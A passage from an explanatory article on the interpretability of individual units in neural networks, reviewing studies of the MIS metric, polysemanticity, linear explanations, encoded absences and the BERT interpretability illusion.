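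The correlation between averages for whole networks was 0.98, but this is less impressive than it looks because it covers 14 experimental conditions, some of which repeat the same network in different settings. Conditions with harder queries would spread the scores out, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among nine networks that all score about 80%.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested the MIS on units that no one had judged before. From each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 they took the 42 units with the highest MIS, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They recruited 236 people to do the forced-choice task on these units. People did significantly better on the units predicted to be easy than on random ones, and significantly worse on the units predicted to be hard. Their scores were close to the predicted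 values, with a correlation of 0.85 across these units. This is better described as a successful prediction made in advance than as a causal experiment, the researchers' term, because they only selected units and didn't change anything inside the networks. Such a prediction is still much stronger evidence than a fit to old data.

The MIS predicts which units people find easy using only the similarity between whole images. It uses no description of the unit and no information about which part of an image matters or what causes the response. People's scores may therefore largely depend on how closely the queries resemble the references. This supports the suspicion that photographs do well in the original task partly because they make matching easy, but it doesn't prove it, since people could find the same units easy for a different reason.

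### What a high score does not certify

The MIS measures whether a unit's extreme images look consistent and differ from the images at the opposite end. It can't show that a label is true, because it is calculated without one. The rigging unit with nine sailing boats at the top of its ranking would probably get a high MIS, since the next image would be another boat. The score would be the same whether a researcher labelled the unit "sailing boat" or "thin dark lines against a bright sky".

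Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and computed its average MIS after every pass through the training images. Before training, when the weights were random, the average was already above 0.5. Judging by their top images, many of these units seemed to depend heavily on colour. Random weights can favour blue images over orange ones, for instance, and a set of blue images looks consistent. The average rose to around 0.93 after the first pass, when the network was still poor at recognising objects, and then declined over the rest of the training as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaced them with more complex ones.

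They also warn against training networks to score well on the MIS. This could produce networks that score highly but whose inner workings remain hard to understand, and users might trust those networks more because of the score.

### A survey of 835 networks

The MIS takes few resources to compute, which made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, almost all from a public library. Each network's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet, the network used in the early human experiments, had the highest. At least by this measure, GoogLeNet is therefore unusually favourable to labelling from top images.

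More accurate networks tended to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. The nine-network study found no such relationship for photographs, but a modest trend is much easier to detect with hundreds of networks. The best units scored similarly in most networks, and the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units with very low scores. In the networks with the most varied units, the scores formed two groups, one only slightly above 50%.

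Units in wider layers tended to have higher scores, which fits the theory of superposition. According to this theory, a network that has to represent more patterns than it has units spreads each pattern across several units. This makes units polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. A wider layer has more units, so its patterns have less need to share them. Width also correlates with other properties, such as depth, so the result is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause.

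Some evidence suggests that the MIS captures more than how tidy a set of images looks to people. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) matched each unit in four vision networks with the most strongly correlated unit in another network. In all 12 comparisons, units with a higher MIS tended to have a closer match. Similar units in separately trained networks probably reflect something in the images rather than an accident of training. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the relationship was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.31).

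### Single units or combinations of units?

All of these comparisons assume that a single unit is the right thing to label, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledged. If superposition is common, a network could contain many clear patterns that nobody can find by examining one unit at a time, and a low score would reflect a poor choice of what to label.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this in three online experiments with 481 participants. They compared single units with learned directions, each of which is a weighted combination of units in the same layer. To find the directions, they put the activations of $n$ images on $p$ units into a table $A$ and approximated it as

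$$A\approx ZD^{\top}$$

where no entry in $Z$ or $D$ is negative. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and it specifies how much each unit contributes. The matching column of $Z$ shows how strongly the direction is present in each image. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, for example, other units in the layer probably respond to only one of them, and the method can use those other units to separate the two patterns.

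The researchers started with 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each unit, they took its 300 top images, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They then ranked images by that direction instead of by the unit. In the first experiment, people did the usual forced-choice task, and each participant saw images only for units or only for directions.

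People did better with directions than with single units in all three experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also found a "semantic confound" in the usual forced-choice task, where people can use the subject matter of the images to choose correctly without recognising the pattern behind the response. They added a control to reduce this confound, and people still did better with directions.

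The choice between units and directions also changed the comparison between networks. Colin and colleagues measured how far each direction $d$ coincided with a single unit, using the formula

$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the direction's weights and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a layer of 100 units, a direction that uses one unit scores 1, a direction that uses 25 units equally scores 0.56, and one that uses all 100 equally scores 0. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units than VGG-16's. ResNet-50 was the easier network to understand when people judged directions, but this advantage didn't appear when they judged single units.

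This weakens the case against scale. If larger or newer networks spread their patterns over more units, a test of single units will underrate them. But the evidence so far doesn't show that they would score higher in a fairer test. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested sparse-autoencoder features from a range of vision transformers. People found the features of self-supervised and foundation models consistently harder to predict than those of supervised ones. (A supervised network learns from labelled images, a self-supervised one learns without labels, and a foundation model is a large general-purpose network.) Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that sparse autoencoders gave no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer with an average MIS of 0.91, but raised the average in a less interpretable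 ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

Labelling a direction from its top images has the same weakness as labelling a unit that way. Colin and colleagues measured how visually coherent a direction's top images are and whether people could recognise the same pattern in new images. A direction with more coherent top images is easier to name, but the name could still fail to describe images at the 95th percentile of activation.

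### Do two groups of units change in opposite directions?

Average clarity can stay flat while some units become clearer and others less clear. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a split in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a study of "Rosetta neurons", which are units with a close counterpart in a separately trained network.

To find Rosetta neurons, which are units that match across networks, researchers generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures, and passed them through a second network that recognises pictures. They correlated the activations of each unit in one network with those of each unit in the other, position by position. Two units counted as a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the larger number of candidate units in large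 networks doesn't by itself explain the matches.

In networks with about 80 million to 5 billion weights, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of all units would fall by 60%.

Dravid and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge units in OpenCLIP networks of different sizes. They gave it each unit's 20 top images, along with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether these showed a single coherent visual feature. At each network size, it judged 500 Rosetta neurons and 500 other units. The share judged coherent rose with network size among the Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

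A made-up example shows how this could produce a flat or falling average. Suppose a small network has 1,000 units, of which 100 are Rosetta neurons. If 60% of the Rosetta neurons and 30% of the others are coherent, the overall share is 33%. Now suppose a network ten times larger has 400 Rosetta neurons, 80% of them coherent, and 9,600 other units, 25% of them coherent. The overall share falls to 27%, although the number of coherent Rosetta neurons has risen from 60 to 320. Someone who sampled units at random would conclude that the larger network is harder to understand, even though it contains many more coherent units.

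This qualifies the finding of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel without contradicting it. They averaged over random units, and their result may well be right for that average. Their networks also had at most 89 million weights, about the size of the smallest vision networks that Dravid and colleagues studied, so the two studies hardly overlap in scale. The studies also use different measures, since judging whether 20 images share a feature isn't the same as predicting which new image will activate the unit.

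GPT-5.4's judgements have the same limitation as the MIS. They concern what the top images have in common, so a unit whose top images are 20 sailing boats could be judged coherent even though it responds to rigging. Dravid and colleagues advise treating the results as trends across groups of units. The matching procedure goes beyond the top images by using a unit's activations on all 50,000 images. But a match shows only that two networks have similar units, and both could respond to rigging.

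Dravid and colleagues also tested two units from a language model, Pythia-6.9B. Both were active on JavaScript code, but only one was a Rosetta neuron. They ran a separate collection of functions in several programming languages through the model. For each unit, they selected the functions with the highest activations until they had about as much code as there was JavaScript in the collection. They scored each selection by F1, which combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of the collection's JavaScript that was selected. The Rosetta neuron's selection scored 0.98, the other unit's scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06.

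Judging by the random score, JavaScript made up about 6% of the collection, so the test covered roughly the top 6% of each unit's ranking. That is close to the 95th percentile used in the hard version of the image task. The label "JavaScript" seemed to suit both units at first, but it predicted the strong responses of only one. The second unit responded to web-programming syntax more broadly. Because there were only two units, both hand-picked, the test can't show how often this happens.

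## What do the top images leave out?

Suppose a researcher runs 50,000 photographs through a network and records one unit's activations. A hundred of the photographs contain pattern A, and the activations on these average 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Another 5,000 contain pattern B, and the activations on these average 5, with the same standard deviation. The remaining 44,900 give activations of about 0.

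The top nine images all show A. So do roughly the top 90, because the highest activation among the 5,000 photographs of B is probably near 8.6. But about 4,200 photographs of B and 100 of A activate the unit above 4, so about 98% of the photographs above that level show B.

Labelling this unit "A" is a different mistake from labelling the rigging unit "sailing boat". The label "sailing boat" applied to hundreds of photographs that barely activated the rigging unit. The label "A" applies only to photographs that activate this unit, but to very few of them. Those photographs account for only 4% of the unit's total activation across the collection.

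The label "A" would still do well in a forced-choice test with queries ranked just below the references, because those would show A too. A query at the 99th percentile would show B, so a person who had learned "A" would have to guess. This may be one reason people's accuracy falls when the queries are less extreme.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images?

Missing B might not matter if the unit's weaker activations don't affect the rest of the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much a unit's effect on the network depends on its strongest activations. They ablated each channel of ResNet-50 in turn, replacing its activation with 0, and recorded how the network's outputs changed on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

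For each photograph they combined the change in accuracy with the change in loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. The loss is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability. Write $h(x)$ for 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, $L(x)$ for the loss, and $\sim k$ for the network without unit $k$. The unit's impact on photograph $x_i$ is

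$$I_k(x_i)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h(x_i)-h_{\sim k}(x_i)}{\sum_j h(x_j)}-\frac{L(x_i)-L_{\sim k}(x_i)}{\sum_j L(x_j)}\right)$$

A positive impact means that the unit improved the answer. Top Impact is the share of the unit's total impact that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of the $N$ photographs with the highest activations:

$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|I_k(x_j)|}$$

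where $x_{(i)}$ is the photograph in $i$-th place in the unit's ranking. If every photograph mattered equally, the top 2% would account for 2% of the impact. ResNet-50 has one initial convolution followed by four stages, and the averages were:

| Photographs included | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
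| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN, a program that labels units, uses 15 top images for each unit. On average, those 15 account for about a quarter of one percent of the unit's impact. They account for so little because there are so few of them. Over all units, a photograph in the top 15 has almost nine times as much impact as an average photograph. Oikarinen and Weng's description of the impact as distributed quite evenly across all inputs is roughly right only for the first convolution.

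However, Top Impact adds up absolute values, so a photograph on which the unit makes the answer worse counts as much as one on which it helps. Suppose a unit improves the answer by 1 on each of its top 100 images. On the other 49,900 photographs it changes the answer by 0.1, for better or worse equally often. The Top Impact of the 100 images is then 100 / (100 + 4,990), or about 2%, the same as the average for stage 4. Yet the small changes cancel out, so the unit's whole net benefit comes from the top 100. Top Impact would also be 2% if all the small changes were improvements, but then about 98% of the net benefit would come from the other photographs.

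Setting the activation to 0 can also exaggerate the importance of ordinary photographs. If the unit usually has an activation of 0.4 even when the picture contains nothing relevant, the later layers adapted to that value during training. Changing it to 0 then disturbs the network on photographs that contain nothing the unit detects.

So top images account for little of what changes when a unit is removed, but some of the other changes could be noise.

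### Describing the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a unit by several concepts with different weights, and to fit the weights to the unit's activations on ordinary photographs as well as the top ones. They call this a linear explanation. Its prediction for a photograph $x$ is

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the photograph contains concept $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The unit in the opening example would have the description "10 × A + 5 × B". The procedure is:

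1. Collect a list of candidate concepts, such as the dataset's category names or several thousand English nouns.
2. Estimate the probability that each concept is in each photograph. This can come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image.
3. On 70% of the photographs, find the weights that minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual activations. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
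4. Build a short description one concept at a time, trying the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeping the one that helps most. Stop at ten concepts, or when another one wouldn't improve the prediction enough.

In the A-and-B example, the label "A" has a correlation of 0.27 with the unit's activations, while "B" has 0.94 and the weighted sum has 0.98. These figures assume that no photograph contains both patterns and that photographs with neither give exactly 0. "B" would therefore be a much better single label than "A", even though pattern B never appears among the top images.

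Real units are much harder to describe. Oikarinen and Weng tested their explanations on photographs they hadn't used for fitting, and they used a different SigLIP network to identify which concepts were present. For units in the last stage of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version of their method predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.38 to the actual ones. The best of three earlier methods, which give each unit a single label based on its highest activations, reached 0.19. In a large vision transformer, the new method reached only 0.22.

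A correlation of 0.38 means the explanation accounts for about 14% of the variation in a unit's activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale from 0 (always predicting the average activation) to 1 (perfect prediction), linear explanations averaged 0.07 and the earlier methods at most about 0.02. Better concepts or a better judge might raise these scores, but the researchers suspect that many units have no short description.

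The comparison favours linear explanations in some ways. They can use up to ten concepts, while the other methods use one, and the researchers fitted them to the same kind of random photographs used in the test. Similar SigLIP networks also produced and judged the explanations, although linear explanations kept their advantage when a network from another family judged them.

A description fitted to the whole range can also leave out rare patterns. If only 10 photographs contained A instead of 100, adding A to the description would account for less than 1% of the variation, and the search might stop before including it. The description would then be just "B", omitting the pattern that excites the unit most. A whole-range description is better used alongside the top images than instead of them.

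Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation ranges of two units in ResNet-50's last stage into eight equal intervals and plotted the categories of the photographs in each. For unit 136, photographs of snow and skiing produced the highest activations, and those of dogs and similar animals produced lower ones. The earlier methods missed the dogs. Unit 140 responded to birds across its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels.

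The plots show which photographs the activations came from, but not which part of each photograph caused them. If many of the dogs in unit 136's photographs were huskies, for example, the unit could be responding to the snow behind them. Painting out the dogs in one test and the background in another would show which the unit responds to.

### Polysemantic units

If unit 136 does respond to dogs as well as snow, it is polysemantic, like the unit for cats, foxes and car bodies that Olah and colleagues showed. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, though people often treat them as the same thing. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition (having more patterns than units) is one possible explanation for it.

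A network can have polysemantic units even when it has enough units for all its patterns. Suppose there are two patterns with strengths $p$ and $q$, and two units with activations $p+q$ and $p-q$. The first unit responds to both patterns, but later layers can recover $p$ as half the sum of the two activations and $q$ as half their difference, so neither of the first unit's responses is a mistake or a side effect. The article also lists the possibilities that the network represents patterns in a nonlinear way, or that its representation does not divide into separate features at all.

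Both patterns must appear among the top images for them to reveal that a unit is polysemantic. B did not appear because its activations were lower. A pattern can also be missing just because it is rare. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to two patterns, but the second appears in only 2% of the photographs that activate the unit. The chance that all nine top images show the first pattern is $0.98^9$, or 83%. With 60 top images, the chance is still 30%.

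Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, describe a unit in ResNet-18 whose top images suggested some of the things it responds to but not spiders. They found the spiders by generating a separate synthetic image for each category of interest. For category $c$, the optimiser looks for an image $x$ that increases

$$a(x)+\gamma\, l_c(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $l_c(x)$ is the network's score for the category, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the category counts. CLIP is also used to push the image towards one that matches the category's name. This can bring out a response that the top images don't show.

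An optimiser rewarded for producing images of spiders will tend to produce them, whichever unit the researcher is studying. Ju and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding the areas where the unit is only weakly active. A stricter control would be to generate spider images for several other units and check whether the original unit responds more strongly to the ones generated for it. Testing the unit on photographs of spiders would be even simpler.

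### Grouping the images by appearance

When a unit's top images look mixed, a researcher can sort them into groups of similar pictures and label each group. A program can do the sorting by representing each picture as a list of numbers, such as its activations in one layer of a network, and grouping pictures whose lists are close together. For the unit that responds to cats and cars, this would probably produce a group of animals and a group of vehicles. Two labels would then describe the unit better than a single label forced to fit all the pictures.

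Grouping can also split a single theme. The rigging unit responds to thin dark lines against a bright background. Suppose its images include sailing boats, power lines and bridge cables. A program that compares whole pictures would probably put the boats in one group and the bridges in another, and the researcher might conclude that the unit responds to two unrelated things. The same could happen with unit 140, with one group for each kind of bird. Many grouping methods also return however many groups the researcher asks for, so getting two groups isn't evidence of two themes.

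A researcher can check a split by cropping or covering parts of each picture to find what drives the unit, then comparing those parts across the two groups. If dark lines drive the unit in both, the groups belong together. If a cat's face drives it in one group and a car's bonnet in the other, the split is probably right. This check could still miss a more abstract property that the two share, such as a rounded front with two bright spots, so a picture that combines the parts in a new way would be a useful further test.

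No method of grouping images can find a theme that is missing from them. In the A-and-B example, sorting the top 90 images might separate different versions of A, but it would not find B. The researcher would first have to add images that activate the unit less strongly.

### Units that respond to something missing

Some units are more active when a particular thing is absent. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept to an image, without changing anything else, lowers the unit's activation.

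A negative weight can produce this effect, as long as something else activates the unit. For example, suppose a unit's total before the ReLU is $2d-3m$, where $d$ is 1 if the picture contains a dog's snout and $m$ is 1 if it contains a lion-like mane:

| Picture | Total before the ReLU | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog without a mane | 2 | 2 |
| Dog with a mane | −1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 |

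The top images would all be dogs without manes. They would also lack teapots, aeroplanes and thousands of other things, so a viewer would have no reason to think the missing mane in particular matters. Synthetic images made to excite the unit have the same problem, because the optimiser removes anything that lowers the activation.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network trained to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" averaged 0.22 on images without one and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added one. But its top patches showed only the red and blue pixels that activated it, so a researcher relying on them would have labelled the output "red or blue" and missed that it was meant to signal the absence of green.

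They recommend also looking at the patches that activate a unit least, measured before the ReLU. Borowski and colleagues gave participants this kind of information through the low reference images in their experiments. Hesse and colleagues point out that Oikarinen and Weng used activations after the ReLU, where a suppressed unit looks the same as an inactive one. In the table above, the unit's response to the dog with a mane would then look the same as its response to the teapot. Some of the information survives, though, because a linear explanation could still give "mane" a negative weight to account for the difference between the two dogs.

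To see how common encoded absences are, Hesse and colleagues studied the last layer before the classifier in three ImageNet networks. For each unit, they took the 100 most activating validation images and pasted a 48-pixel square patch into a random corner. The average activations were:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
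| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, a random patch lowered the activation by about a tenth, while the least activating patch lowered it by more than two thirds. The effects of the least activating and random patches differed significantly for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 in the vision transformer.

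These counts probably overstate how many units depend on a meaningful absence. The activations for the convolutional networks are averages over all positions, so a patch chosen for its low values will pull down the average even if the unit responds to the dog in the middle of the picture as strongly as before. For the vision transformer, the researchers used the lowest value at any position, which is even more sensitive to a single patch. Almost any unit with some negative weights will have patches that lower its activation more than random ones do. The experiment therefore shows that nearly every unit has something that lowers its activation, but not that every unit has the role of detecting an absence.

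Hesse and colleagues also tested whether such patches affect the network's answers. They took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important unit for each answer, and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches around the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of this could be because the patches contained evidence for another answer. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore affects the answers, but much less than the first result suggests.

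Units that were important for one category often seemed to be suppressed by features of a similar category. For instance, one unit that was important for Border Collies had low activations on patches of Leonbergers, a large long-haired breed. This could help the network tell similar breeds apart. But the researchers picked three of the eight lowest patches for each illustration to show a consistent theme. For two units, the full sets of eight showed several different things, so a unit's lowest-activating patches can be as mixed as its highest.

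*What is Missing?* also gives a practical reason to look for absences. The researchers trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful sticker next to it and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that penalises the network for using the sticker as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a sticker, apparently because it used the absence of a sticker as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of that absence as well raised the figure to 43%.

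The "not" in a label doesn't always refer to this kind of suppression. Some methods produce labels such as "water but not blue" by checking which concepts overlap with the unit's active regions in the probe dataset. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts that one such method had marked with "not", activations in VGG19 were 2.51, barely lower than the 2.53 with random patches. The label may correctly describe which photographs excite the unit without naming anything that suppresses it.

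### When a score hides a second meaning

A test of a label can miss the same things that the top images miss. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this in language models, using sparse-autoencoder features instead of single units. In the usual procedure, one language model writes a label for a feature from text that strongly activates it, and another uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other text.

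They give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens (words or parts of words). If someone labels it "Socrates" and tests the label on 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that none of them activates the feature. The label then gets a perfect score by predicting no activation every time, even though it leaves out Los Angeles.

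Zhang and Wang instead give the judge three pieces of text, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ask it to rank them using only the label. The label "Socrates" will probably fail this test whenever the high example is about Los Angeles. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct label with one that swapped the strong and middling responses. Their method scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A common method that predicts activation on a scale did so for 67, and methods that only test whether the feature is active did so for at most 22.

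They then tested more than 600 autoencoders to see whether the features that matter most are also the clearest. They ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation. The judge put all three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would score about 17%. The difference was significant overall but not in two of the seven types of autoencoder, where the dominant features did slightly better.

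Lower scores don't prove that the dominant features are polysemantic, since a feature with one vague meaning would also be hard to rank. Zhang and Wang found further evidence of polysemanticity in artificial data with known concepts, where dominant features were less likely to respond to only one concept. Still, a gap of about two points is too small to suggest that the dominant features are much worse than the others. The change in testing method is more useful for labelling units in vision networks. Test examples should come from the whole activation range and include enough strong activations to expose a second meaning.

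### The defence of strong activations

The opposite view is that a unit's strongest responses are the best evidence of what it detects, and that many of its weak ones are noise. According to the theory of superposition, patterns that share units interfere with one another. Suppose a network represents pattern A mainly with one unit, and pattern B mainly with several others but slightly with A's unit too. Every picture of B then activates A's unit a little, although the network doesn't need this response to recognise B. Including B in the unit's label would describe its activations more accurately but its purpose less so.

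Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, give the most detailed defence of this kind for a single unit. They claim that a unit in an early layer of InceptionV1 detects curves at a particular orientation. They sampled images from across the unit's full range of activations, before the ReLU. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the weaker positive ones from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Activations near zero mostly came from straight lines, and the most negative ones from curves facing a very different way. So the weak responses were mostly to poorer versions of what produced the strong ones, and the lowest activations indicated that the curve was absent.

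Cammarata checked this by sorting more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The categories matched the activations well at the top of the range, but the unit was active in only 11% of cases and most of those activations were weak. To avoid giving the many weak activations too much importance, the researchers weighted each activation by its size. If $p(a)$ is how often an activation $a$ occurs, its contribution to the unit's average is

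$$a\,p(a)$$

Clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the total. In the A-and-B example, A would make up only 4%, so this measure can show whether a unit's top images represent most of its output.

The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had not put in either of those categories. The researchers suggest that labelling mistakes and noise explain this, and they found subtle curves in many of these images when they traced which features in the previous layer had contributed to the activation. Their explanation is plausible, but tracing back from a curve detector may make faint curves easier to find. The evidence also comes from one person sorting images for one early unit, and a unit in a late layer could behave very differently.

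Cammarata and colleagues could defend the strong activations because they had also examined the weak ones and tested directly what activates the unit. Many of the images that activate it most strongly are clocks, so a researcher who saw only those might have labelled it "clock". Cammarata and colleagues ruled this out by drawing simple curves without any clocks. Some of these drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

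### Telling interference from a second function

In the A-and-B example, the unit's response to B could be a second function or interference. Finding that the B pictures look alike doesn't show which it is, because if B's representation overlaps with the unit, every picture of B will excite it. Pasting B into other photographs doesn't show this either, because the activation should rise in either case.

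The strength of the unit's response to B helps indicate whether the response is interference. Superposition normally involves patterns whose representations overlap only slightly, so one interfering pattern should produce a weak response. If B activates the unit half as strongly as A does, interference is a less likely explanation than if B activates it a tenth as strongly. But several interfering patterns in the same picture can add up to a larger response.

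A more direct test is to remove the response only on photographs of B and record whether each removal helps or harms the network's recognition of B. Removing the response means replacing the activation with its usual value for photographs that contain neither pattern. If the unit has a second function, removing its response should usually make recognition worse. If the response is interference, removing it should make little difference or even help. Top Impact can't distinguish these outcomes because it counts help and harm alike.

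Even this test could go wrong. If other units also represent B, they may compensate for the loss, making the response seem unnecessary. The later layers may also have learned to subtract the interference that B usually causes, in which case removing that interference would make the network's answers worse even though it was never useful. Looking at how the later layers use the unit would therefore help.

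This is fairly easy for unit 136, because it feeds almost directly into ResNet-50's category scores. The network averages the unit's activation over the image, multiplies it by a separate weight for each category, and adds the result to that category's score. If the unit's dog response is useful, its weights for dogs should be clearly higher than its average weight across all categories. If its weights for skiing and snow are above average but its weights for dogs are not, interference would be the better explanation, and a label based on the top images would be closer to what the network uses the unit for.

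## Why can different datasets suggest different concepts for the same unit?

Deleting the 100 photographs of pattern A from the dataset in the A-and-B example would leave only B in the unit's top images, although the unit itself would be unchanged. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the units they studied often had a clear theme within each dataset, but the theme changed from one dataset to the next.

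"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" studied a language model, so its top examples were sentences instead of images. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a network that turns a sentence into lists of numbers that other programs can use to classify or compare text.

### A unit with three themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues searched four collections of English text, or corpora:

| Corpus | Contents | Entries |
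|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions from a question-and-answer website | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | A random sample of the encyclopedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

BERT adds a special marker to the start of every sentence, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one unit, ranked the sentences in each corpus by that activation, and read the top ten.

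For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top QNLI sentences described dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from the novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each corpus suggests a reasonable label, and a researcher who read only one corpus would have no reason to doubt its label.

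To see how common this was, the researchers picked units at random and compared them with random directions. A random direction is a weighted sum of all 768 activations, with the weights chosen at random. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time, which were a unit's top ten, a random direction's top ten, or ten sentences picked at random. They looked for any property that at least three of the ten shared, such as a topic or a sentence structure. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not which of the three kinds of set they were reading. Two annotators judged each set:

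| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

The last column covers only the sets in which annotators found a pattern. The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones, but the theme depended on the corpus. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four corpora.

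That average is less reliable than the percentages. The counts for the separate corpora add up to exactly 25, so the 25 "units" seem to be 25 sets of sentences, each from one corpus, and the average is probably based on fewer than 25 units. A single set can also contain two patterns, so some units may have had two patterns without any disagreement between corpora.

### Where the themes come from

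Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The simplest is that people see patterns too readily. In 19 of 58 individual judgements, or about a third, annotators found a pattern in a set of random sentences. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set, while two others recorded fewer than 0.6. A researcher who labels units alone should therefore expect to see patterns in some sets that have none. But this tendency can't be the main explanation, because annotators found patterns far more often in the top-activating sentences.

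The suggested concepts also differ because the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A sentence's 768 activations can serve as the coordinates of a point. In a two-dimensional map of these points, each corpus formed its own cluster. A simple classifier could also distinguish most of the corpora using only the activations.

Suppose there are only two units, and questions about songs lie at (3, 5) while sentences about dated events lie at (3, −5). If nothing else in either corpus activates the first unit above 3, these will be its top sentences. The two groups are far apart in the space because they activate the second unit very differently. The first unit's ranking doesn't reflect that difference, but a reader sees the whole sentence.

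This explains why the themes differ between corpora, but not why there are themes at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes to BERT's tendency to place sentences with similar meanings close together in its embedding space. The sentences that lie farthest along almost any direction may therefore include a cluster of similar ones, so the top ten can have a theme even if the unit doesn't detect it.

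They tested this by comparing two sets of numbers for each top sentence: its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours, and its similarity to the other top sentences. If the top ten come from one neighbourhood, the two sets should look alike. If the two sets are drawn as histograms, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the heights of their $k$-th bars, the locality score is

$$L=\frac{\sum_k \min(u_k,\,v_k)}{\sum_k \max(u_k,\,v_k)}$$

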